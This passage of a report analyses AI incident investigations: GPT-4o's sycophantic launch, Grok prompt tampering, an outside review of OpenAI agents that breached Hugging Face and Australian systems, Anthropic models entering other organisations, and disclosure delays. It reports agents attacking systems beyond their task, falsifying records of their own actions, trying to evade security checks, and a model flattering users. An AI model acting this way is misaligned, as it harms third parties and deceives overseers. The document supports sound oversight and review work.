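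Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. That criticism is fair, but the decision was less foolish than it looks now. Testers will have doubts about many releases, and a company that stopped for every doubt would release very little. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so it had little evidence of how often testers' doubts predicted real problems. It could gather that evidence by recording each objection before launch and later comparing it with what users reported.

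Investigators using CAST would start from the constraint that ChatGPT should not flatter people. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already included that rule. Testers noticed a breach but could not block the launch. The safety staff had the power to block launches but no test for flattery, and the product leaders had numbers showing that people liked the model. Nobody seems to have had both the job of enforcing the rule and the power to do it, which is probably the main reason the testers' unease did not stop the release.

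At the organisational level, an investigator would ask why the test did not exist. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that research was not part of its release process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI had hired a company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, and by April 2025 the rate at which they returned had become an important measure of success.

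Feedback from troubled users was weak too. In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the company's investigations team searched for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, not signs of distress, so OpenAI could not see how common such conversations were.

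### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an optional early trial for interested users, and said it would announce small updates along with their known limitations. These measures address the lack of a rule, but they would be stronger if OpenAI had also said who may block a launch and what happens when that person and the product team disagree.

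The pressures behind the decision changed less. OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG internally, and described it as more balanced. But Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that these included GG. The company did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. Some surely do, but return rates also count people who come back for the flattery.

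### Grok and the unauthorised employee

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a different approach in May 2025, when its chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions on X. The company said that on May 14 someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, getting round its code review. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI promised extra checks so that employees could not repeat this. It would also publish Grok's prompts, IT-Online reported. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

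If the account is accurate, the employee's act explains why Grok changed when it did, but not why one person could change a public chatbot's instructions alone or why the main safeguard was a review that people could skip. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, when co-founder Igor Babuschkin publicly pointed to an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. Blaming that employee did not prevent the same kind of change three months later, though outsiders cannot tell whether the same gap remained.

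The company could publish the employee's role and permissions, how many others had the same access, and whether colleagues routinely skipped the review too. It need not publish the employee's name, and privacy is a good reason not to. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, asked companies to disclose manual changes to a model's behaviour and to keep audit trails. She welcomed the publication of prompts but warned that it might be "transparency theater".

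In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. xAI blamed a code change that reactivated old instructions for about 16 hours, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. xAI said it had tested the instructions piece by piece to find the harmful ones. This was a much better technical explanation than the one it gave in May, but xAI still did not explain who had reviewed the change or why tests had not caught its effects before release.

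The May and July incidents broke the same constraint, that nobody should change the instructions reaching Grok without reviewing the change and testing the results. This connection is easy to miss if the explanations stop at an employee in May and a piece of code in July. A safeguard on edits to the prompt file might not cover code that adds instructions elsewhere. xAI would have had a better chance of preventing the July incident if it had looked in May for every way instructions could reach the model.

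### Why blame makes people quiet

Blame also limits what investigators can find out. Reason (1997), a psychologist who studied human error, described a "blame cycle" in which managers see mistakes as careless choices and respond with warnings and punishment. This does little to prevent mistakes because people seldom make them on purpose. The managers then take the next mistake as defiance and punish harder. Investigators need people to admit to shortcuts and to alarms they explained away, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on June 27, and few people will do so if they expect to be punished.

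The best-known evidence comes from Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of medication errors, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. She expected better-led hospital units to make fewer errors, but they had higher recorded error rates. A second researcher, who did not know the figures, observed the units and found that they differed in how openly staff could discuss mistakes. Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were probably more willing to report errors, rather than making more of them. The study covered only eight units and did not assign leaders at random, so it supports the link between fear and silence but does not prove it.

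An AI developer that starts logging anomalies should expect the count to rise, and should not read the rise as declining safety. A team that reports no anomalies may need closer examination than one that reports many.

US aviation encourages people to report safety problems by limiting the penalties they face. Pilots and others send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, does not receive their names. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or licence suspension, though the regulator may still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate acts.

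The bargain also influences what people report. *Engineering a Safer World* cites a NASA study of nine years of helicopter reports in which broken regulations were by far the largest category. The NASA researchers thought this might reflect reporters' wish for immunity rather than the true pattern of problems. Such reports are useful for learning that a hazard exists, but they are a poor measure of how common it is.

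### When blame is deserved

Critics of blameless review say it can excuse recklessness. An engineer who knowingly disables a monitor to meet a deadline has done something worse than misread an alert, and colleagues who see no consequences may conclude that the rules are optional. Executives can also benefit from protection that reviewers meant for junior staff, because a report that says "we" made every decision hides who overruled a warning.

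The usual approach is a "just culture", which protects honest mistakes and holds people accountable for recklessness, sabotage and concealment. A common test is whether a competent colleague with the same training, information and pressures might have done the same. For the GPT-4o launch the answer is probably yes, which suggests the cause lay in the measures executives were using. For the Grok change in May, the answer depends on whether others at xAI also skipped review.

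The researchers who criticised root cause analysis also find problems with the decision trees some hospitals use to sort acts into acceptable and unacceptable, which can miss how messy the surrounding system was. They would rather have one body investigate in order to learn and leave misconduct to others, such as professional regulators and courts, with clear rules on when to refer a case. A developer could do much the same by keeping disciplinary staff out of the investigation and giving employees, before any incident, a list of the few acts that investigators must refer. If it writes the list afterwards, people will suspect that it did so with a particular person in mind.

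### Protection for people who speak up

A promise of blameless review protects employees only as long as their managers keep it. Some of those who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries did so anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. OpenAI staff already had reason to be wary. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and the company released former employees from the terms. Such agreements can keep investigators from learning why a system works as it does, because the people who built it and then left may be the only ones who remember.

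California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. This protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with power to act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported. The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026.

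The California protections cover only employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and the Act defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A tester's concern that GPT-4o was too flattering would almost certainly have fallen outside that definition. Other laws might protect someone who reported a suspected crime or breach of regulations, but the testers had only a doubt about a product. The effect of that doubt depended on whether anyone inside OpenAI had to answer it before the launch.

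## Bringing in outside technical reviewers

An internal tester who doubts a product has to raise those doubts with the people who want to release it. Outside reviewers don't work for those people and can often publish what they find, but they usually see only what the AI developer agrees to show them. The review of the Hugging Face incident by METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, appears to be the fullest public example. The reviewers described the terms they worked under, their drafts and some of their own mistakes, so readers can judge how the conditions affected the result.

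### The terms at OpenAI

On July 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood would assess the models' behaviour and that their work would inform its own technical report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6 and again on August 15 and 16, for six days in all. METR took no payment, as is its policy, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data. The three spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

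The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what happened in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the evaluation itself had contributed. The first six resembled questions in a proposal that METR had published the day before, on how outsiders should investigate agents' misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It was a sensible question, since the evaluation had contributed by including so many impossible tasks. But it concerned the design of a test, and none of the seven questions asked how training had produced the behaviour.

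METR had proposed that question too, along with whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. All three were out of scope, as were the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs.

OpenAI also chose the period the review covered. It ran from June 26, the date OpenAI gave for a model first gaining administrator access to the package store, to July 13, the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. This excluded the late May sighting and the days from July 14 to July 19, when agents got further into OpenAI's own systems. Nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The June 27 alert fell within the period, but the seven questions did not cover how staff had handled it.

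According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough inquiry needs interviews with staff, full transcripts or test environments, and the ability to run every model involved. OpenAI eventually gave the reviewers the interviews and most of the transcripts, but not access to the main model. A few months earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all let METR use their most capable internal models for a general study of risk, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). OpenAI may have been more restrictive this time because of security worries about a model that had just attacked another company.

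### How more transcripts changed the findings

The reviewers began with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, but the full set of entries arrived late on the last day of the first visit. Their August 1 draft warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. Two days later they sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data and offered to go ahead without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying that a complete set would take much longer to put together.

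On the second visit, METR tested how much was missing from its transcripts. It picked 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but it could find the agents that wrote only three of those 15 in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more carefully for the same 15 and found six, then ran a larger test and estimated that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity. On August 12, OpenAI sent the reviewers that result and invited them back to look at a fuller set.

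OpenAI has not explained why it could supply in mid-August much of what had seemed too slow to assemble on August 3. It may have had more time. Another possible reason is that METR's second draft warned that the reviewers could be missing important events, and gave a measurement to support this. A company would find it harder to publish alongside that warning than alongside a general caution about limited data.

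The way OpenAI chose the transcripts mattered as much as their number. A set picked for signs of the intrusion, like the early one, can help reviewers follow an attack but not estimate how many agents joined it, because agents that stayed out are less likely to be included. Only the later set, which included every run that mentioned the main message board, let METR estimate the share of the board's agents that had joined, about 58%. METR still could not say much about the rest of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, since most of them were not in the set.

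On the third visit, the reviewers also found that some agents had falsified the record of their own actions, which the first automated search for deception had missed. They found some examples while following up an earlier search, then searched for that behaviour alone and identified at least 96 transcripts containing it. If they had published after the two planned days, they would probably have reported that agents wanted to tamper with the evidence, without knowing that some had succeeded. They discovered this partly because they had more time and partly because they had more transcripts.

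Computing power also limited the work. OpenAI first allowed the reviewers to process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and later to 400 million. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each (METR said only that they often ran to many millions), one pass over all of them would take about 2 hours 40 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. METR made twelve such passes, which would have taken more than 32 hours at the first limit.

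By the end, people's reading time had become the bottleneck. The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the reviewers said they had no time to make much use of the results of three of the twelve passes, including one that looked for sophisticated attempts to evade security checks.

### What 100 messages can prove

On the third visit the reviewers repeated their test with the fuller set. They drew another 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search for the moment when each one was written. It found the exact action for 93. For six more it found the likely writer, but not the action, and for one it found nobody. (METR's breakdown of the six adds up to seven, a slip too small to matter.)

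The table gives each test's results and the range of true shares reasonably compatible with them. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated here from the counts.

| Test | Transcripts searched | Messages traced | Range for the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first test, attack messages only | About 285 | 3 of 15 | 4–48% |
| OpenAI's closer search for the same messages | About 285 | 6 of 15 | 16–68% |
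| OpenAI's larger test | About 285 | About 75 of 300 | 20–30% |
| METR's final test, writer identified | About 1,300 | 99 of 100 | 95% to nearly 100% |
| METR's final test, exact action found | About 1,300 | 93 of 100 | 86–97% |

Even 15 messages were enough to show that something was badly wrong with the early set, but not how much was missing. The test is therefore very useful to outsiders, who can run it with little effort and without trusting the developer about whether the data is complete.

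To see how much the final test proves, let m be the share of messages written by agents whose transcripts were missing. The chance that a random sample of 100 contains no more than one such message is:

(1 − m)¹⁰⁰ + 100 × m × (1 − m)⁹⁹

If m were 10%, a result as good as METR's would turn up about once in 3,000 samples. At 5% it would turn up in about 4% of samples, and at 3% in about 19%. So the test all but rules out an m of 10%, makes 5% unlikely and can't distinguish 3% from 1%. METR concluded that its agents were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity, which is a fair best guess from 99 out of 100 but slightly stronger than the sample can support alone. A random sample of 100 is about as informative for a board of 63,000 messages as for one of a million.

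The sample is less informative about rare agents or those that wrote little. If 50 agents were missing and each had written ten messages, they would account for 500 of the board's roughly 63,000 messages, and a sample of 100 would have a 45% chance of containing none of them. An agent that read the board but never wrote could not appear in the sample at all. The test therefore offers little reassurance to an investigator worried about one unusually dangerous agent.

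The test also covers only messages that survived on this board between July 7 and 13. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages passing through the package store, and METR found this plausible without checking it closely. Agents exchanged some files elsewhere. METR also told its AI agent to keep trying creative methods when a search failed, which could have encouraged it to claim a match on thin evidence. A person could test for this by reviewing 20 of the 93 matches by hand.

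### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed from the start that the reviewers could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other information that was not already public. The reviewers negotiated wording to mark where information had been removed. They stated at the top of the report that, apart from the cuts they pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This statement is valuable because the reviewers had seen the removed material, but readers cannot check it.

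METR first estimated that resets of the agents' working environments had wiped out 7.5% of their activity after they found the board, then lowered the estimate to 3–4%. OpenAI's cuts removed both the method for estimating how long the resets lasted and the reasons for lowering the figure, so outside readers cannot check why it changed.

OpenAI also limited how much of the agents' reasoning the public could read. The reviewers' private report quoted more than 100 passages verbatim, and OpenAI let them publish 30. The reviewers paraphrased others and marked where they were unsure what an agent had meant. The agents wrote in a clipped style that the reviewers struggled to follow, so readers of a paraphrase may not know that the original was ambiguous.

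Over four rounds of comments, OpenAI suggested changes to the report's content, structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and the reviewers accepted some of them. The reviewers wrote in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They said these concerns affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating cuts, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

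Goodwill evidently did not stop the reviewers from publishing that hundreds of agents had attacked another company, that many knew this was outside their task, and that the reviewers had found no agent that tried to alert a human. It more likely affected what they emphasized or which of two defensible wordings they chose. Readers cannot identify those choices without the earlier drafts. The reviewers could publish those drafts once the secrets in them have lost their value.

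The reviewers also depended on OpenAI because their own AI agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company let them use for free. In one case they examined, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-looking description. The reviewers' AI agent that wrote up the case did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. A second AI agent that the reviewers had look at the case suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. METR warned that, as a result, its selection of anecdotes might be too charitable to the agents under investigation.

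### The critics' case and the replies

Critics mostly praised the reviewers but objected to the terms of the review. They thought three people were too few and the questions too narrow, especially since the review did not cover the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's own network. CrowdStrike and other advisers were helping OpenAI check what had happened there, but they worked for the company. Critics also objected that OpenAI controlled the review, since it set the scope, supplied the data and credits, could cut the text, and could decline to invite METR next time. They wanted something closer to an air-accident investigation, in which the airline cannot edit the findings.

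METR stated plainly what it had not examined. It has argued that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one gives the public basic facts sooner, The Decoder reported. That argument justifies a narrow inquiry only if somebody then does the fuller investigation, and the terms METR described did not commit OpenAI to one.

OpenAI also gave the reviewers more access when they showed they needed it. Without the reviewers, the public would have had only OpenAI's account, which itself drew on their work. METR did not read OpenAI's report before publication or vouch for it, which at least kept OpenAI from presenting its claims as independently confirmed.

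Some critics argued that METR should have withdrawn publicly once it was clear that important events were out of scope. Threatening to withdraw would have put pressure on OpenAI, which had already announced the review. But companies will stop inviting a reviewer that makes this threat often, and withdrawing in August would have left the public knowing less about what the agents did.

Even with more time, people would have had to rely on AI analysis. A person reading 250 words a minute needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens. Even if each of the 1,300 transcripts had been only a million tokens long, reading them all would have taken 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years. More time would have let people check more of the AI agents' work, and access to the main model would have let them test explanations instead of inferring them.

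On balance, the critics are right about the terms of the review but sometimes draw too strong a conclusion from them. The review is good evidence about what agents did on the main board from July 7 to 13, because the reviewers could test whether the evidence they had was nearly complete. It provides little evidence about OpenAI's conduct, and nobody should cite it as outside approval of the company's safeguards or repairs. The dependence on goodwill is harder to fix than the scope, because even with an extra week on site, the reviewers would still be there at the company's invitation. Laws on audits and incident reports, covered in the next section, might change that.

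### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons for caution. A company that opens its records may expose trade secrets and draw more criticism than one that says nothing, which teaches other companies to keep quiet. METR accepted some of this reasoning when it worried about discouraging future invitations.

Outside reviewers can also be hacked. METR (2026) described two incidents of its own. In the March 2026 incident, attackers stole a credential for its account with a developer of public models and used it for three weeks. The usage would have cost METR about $600,000 if the developer had not provided the credits for free. METR's staff were slow to notice, partly because they were used to running very large tests and seeing odd errors during them. The on-call responders at OpenAI made a similar mistake on June 27, when an authorised evaluation seemed to explain the alarm.

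In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to advanced models, probed METR's systems for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR accidentally left a public route to a database of unpublished evaluation data. The database was not meant to hold anything sensitive, but staff had mistakenly added some data from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR investigated with its security consultants and found no sign that the attackers had taken any sensitive data. It has since hired a head of security, separated its public services from its internal ones and increased its monitoring.

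These cases give developers good reason to control where reviewers keep evidence, but much less reason to restrict which questions they ask. At OpenAI, the three investigators worked on the company's premises and received their draft and some supporting material at outside accounts only after the first visit. Adding the week after July 13 to their remit would have let them read more transcripts without necessarily storing any more on METR's computers. It is harder to control what reviewers remember, so companies also use confidentiality agreements and check drafts before publication.

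Before publishing its account of the security incidents, METR showed it to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes. The companies had a legitimate interest in seeing it because their data was at risk. METR's habit of checking with developers thus extends to what it writes about itself.

### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic offered METR better terms. On July 30 it had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during cyber evaluations. The models had been instructed that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it open. When Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on August 31, it was still only planning an outside review. By the time it published its own fuller assessment in September, it had signed an agreement with METR.

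The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic has allowed its employees to share confidential information with the investigators. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, but the agreement would let Anthropic stop after eight weeks.

Preparing for the inquiry led Anthropic to a fourth incident. The company had found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, its staff noticed a group of transcripts that the search had missed, including one or more from the fourth incident, which dated from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. Having to show its records to METR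 seems to have made the company check its own search.

Anthropic's change of mind also shows why reviewers need to run the models. In July the company described the events as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers later restarted the models from points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 continued taking harmful actions even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. A reviewer who had only the transcripts could easily have made the same mistake.

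METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November, when the first eight weeks would have been ending. On November 5, it released a report on how fast Anthropic's models are improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* noted that this report was separate from the work on hacking incidents. The report still gives some idea of what Anthropic might allow METR to publish.

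METR spent about 11 weeks on that study and had access to results from unreleased models, data on training and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

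Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what was driving the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and help others go faster too, increasing the risks that worried METR. He also said METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions. METR's Ajeya Cotra said publicly that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

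McCandlish's argument is reasonable for a study of how to make AI research faster, because publishing the evidence would practically give competitors the method. It is weaker for an incident report, whose readers mostly need to know what a model did, what it had permission to do and who noticed. Little of that would help a competitor train a better model. If Anthropic cuts the incident report as heavily, it will need a different justification.

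### Embedded evaluators and levels of assurance

The reviewers of the Hugging Face incident arrived ten days after the alert that set off OpenAI's company-wide response, and had to learn the systems, vocabulary and data while writing their report. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer full-time, could avoid much of that delay. Anthropic has promised to embed evaluators as part of its commitment to slow the pace of frontier AI development, and took the first step in October by giving six METR staff access. McCandlish said that the November report began well before this and was a separate project, so it should not count as evidence of how embedding works.

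An on-site evaluator could ask for records before anyone deletes them and hear about warnings that no formal report mentions. After the June 27 alert, an evaluator could have asked why agents in a cyber evaluation were using a package store to communicate with one another. But the evaluator would have had to know about the alert, and OpenAI's own incident leaders apparently did not. Agreements with embedded evaluators should therefore give them access to the incident log as well as the models.

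Evaluators who work inside a company for months risk adopting their colleagues' sense of what is normal, and may be reluctant to embarrass people they see every day. To reduce this risk, the developer could rotate evaluators, and the evaluators' employer could have someone who has never worked on site review their conclusions. Six people also can't watch everything, so embedded evaluators will still rely on the company's employees to point out problems.

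In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, proposed four levels of assurance to make audits of leading AI developers comparable. The lowest level covers particular systems over a limited time. The highest involves continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

The Hugging Face review belongs near the bottom of a scale like this because it was short and the company decided what to hand over. Embedded evaluators come closer to continuous checking, but continuous access does not by itself protect against deception. For that, auditors would need records that do not pass through the people under scrutiny, such as copies that the developer's systems automatically send to protected storage. METR's random sample of messages was a modest step in this direction because it could reveal missing transcripts whatever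 OpenAI said about them, but it would not have revealed messages missing from the board itself.

A published level would also help readers, who now see "independent" applied to very different reviews. Companies might be tempted to buy the lowest level and advertise that they had passed an audit, but publishing the scope and the auditor's doubts beside the level would make that harder.

### Questions for judging a review's independence

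Nobody can settle a review's independence by asking only whether the company paid for it. METR takes no fees and lives on donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, yet it relies on developers for access and for the use of their models. The following questions get closer to what matters:

- Who chose the questions, and could the reviewers add one after seeing the evidence? A list that leaves out management's decisions can produce an accurate report about the model and no information about the company.
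- Who chose the evidence? Reviewers should be able to state the search rule, so that somebody else could repeat it, and to test for gaps with a sample they drew themselves.
- Could they rerun the system with one condition changed? Otherwise they may have to take a model's stated reasons at face value.
- Did they see what the company cut, and could they say whether it mattered? For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied its report both with and without the cuts, so METR could compare them.
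- Have they ever published a disagreement with the company? In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Reviewing a different Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed with the overall conclusion but called several of the claims beneath it weak. A reviewer that has only ever agreed may be working with excellent companies, but readers have no way to tell.
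- What would they lose by upsetting the company? The answer should include future access, computing credits and the reviewers' next jobs, as well as fees.
- Whose tools did they use to analyse the evidence, and how much did people check by hand?
- Does anyone have to answer the findings? A company can praise an independent review and then do nothing about it, unless it has promised beforehand to reply to each finding by a set date, in public, and to let the same reviewers say whether the reply is good enough.

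## Reporting the incident outside the company

Outside reviewers can examine an incident only after someone discloses it. A developer may need to tell governments, other companies, the public and the people its model harmed, and each has a different use for the information.

The injured party needs to be told most urgently, because it may have a security hole to close or logs to save before they are deleted. It may also not know that anything happened. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared in October 2026 before an Australian parliamentary inquiry into a breach of a government health website, and agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. Governments can warn other possible victims and decide whether anyone broke the law. Other developers can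 look for the same behaviour in their own models. The public needs the facts to judge how much risk these companies should be allowed to take.

Identifying the injured party can take time. A week after admitting its part in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said that its models had also got into four accounts on four public services, and that it would tell the owners directly. Reuters reported that the cloud company Modal Labs was affected. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Hugging Face then corrected its own account to say that the agents had used something a Modal customer had left open, and that Modal's infrastructure was not compromised. In such a case, both the host and its customer need the warning, since the customer has to close the opening.

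### From event to notice

The table compares five disclosures from 2026. The Google case comes from Hashim's *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dated the first Anthropic cases to April.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | First notice | Event to notice | Explanation |
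|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Ended July 13 | July 20 | To Hugging Face on July 20, to the public on July 21 | 7 days | OpenAI had not known that its agents were responsible |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | By August 12 | To the agency on September 10; the prime minister told the public on September 23 | 84 days | OpenAI wanted to establish the facts first |
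| Anthropic's models in three organisations | From April | After a search of old transcripts | To the public on July 30 | 3 to 4 months | Staff had believed the tests had no internet access |
| A fourth Anthropic case | January | August | To the public in September | 7 to 8 months | The first search had missed it |
| Google's models in other companies' systems | May | July | To the public in mid-September, after a Wall Street Journal report | About 4 months | Hashim reported none |

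The total delay is the time a company took to notice an incident plus the time it then took to tell anyone. OpenAI took a week to link its agents to the Hugging Face incident but contacted the company the day it did. In the Medicare case, it took about eight weeks to notice and another four to tell anyone. Google knew for between six and eleven weeks before it said anything publicly, although it may have told the affected companies privately. Better monitoring would help companies notice incidents sooner, but only a rule on disclosure would get them to report incidents sooner.

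The often-quoted figure of 84 days, which appears in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, runs from the US date of the breach to the Australian date of OpenAI's email. The breach began on June 18 in the United States, when it was already early morning on June 19 in Canberra. The email arrived on September 10 in Canberra, when it was still September 9 in San Francisco. The actual interval was just under 83 days.

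### An email to the wrong address

The best record of any of these notices comes from nearly 100 pages of messages that Australia's government released on November 23. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranged them by date. OpenAI had asked an internal research model to look up public spending on medicines. When the model could not find the figures, it got into non-public parts of a portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no sign that the model had read anyone's medical records.

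OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, during a review prompted by the Hugging Face incident. Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on September 1, and Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's head of global policy, met senior officials on September 14. According to Hashim, neither Altman nor O'Leary appears to have mentioned the breach. If they did not know about it, the security staff had not passed on the finding for weeks, and colleagues with direct access to ministers went to meetings unprepared. Otherwise, the company chose not to raise the breach in these meetings, which were a better channel than email.

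OpenAI instead emailed a mailbox meant for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday, September 10, and staff found it about 35 hours later in their daily check. They began validating the report on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, when they also told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-intelligence agency. The portal went offline that evening, five days and 15 hours after the email arrived. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on September 19.

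OpenAI was responsible for the four-week delay before the email and for the choice of mailbox. Services Australia's handling then left the portal open for most of another week. The agency had rated the incident low-impact, which was fair for the data involved but overlooked how unusual the intruder was. A phone call to the Signals Directorate would probably have saved several days, since the Directorate contacted OpenAI the day after it heard.

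ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI first attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon gave the inquiry the same reason and then rejected it, saying the company had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. Checking first had some merit, because OpenAI was searching billions of runs and repeated false alarms would lead agencies to ignore its warnings. But Services Australia held the server logs, and could have checked them on August 12 if OpenAI had sent just the portal's address and the time of the visit.

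The injured party may also want to keep an incident quiet. On September 18 a member of the minister's staff worried that OpenAI might publish first, and the agency's security chief replied that he would ask the company to release nothing without mutual agreement. An agency can reasonably ask for time to fix a vulnerability before it becomes public, but the portal had already been offline for three days. A rule that developers must wait for the injured party's consent could delay publication indefinitely, so it needs a publication deadline.

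It is also hard to decide which events deserve a notice. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduced OpenAI's list of four Australian bodies. At the Medicare portal, the model had clearly gone where it was not allowed. At a Victorian health agency, OpenAI could not tell how much of the material its agents had retrieved was meant to be public. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, attempts to get past access controls failed, and what the agents downloaded seems to have been public. That last case was a near miss, but the institute would still want to know about the attempts.

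### Deadlines that companies set themselves

On September 16, six days after emailing Services Australia, OpenAI published a voluntary disclosure policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff then decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the three tracks on which staff place cases. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed deadline.

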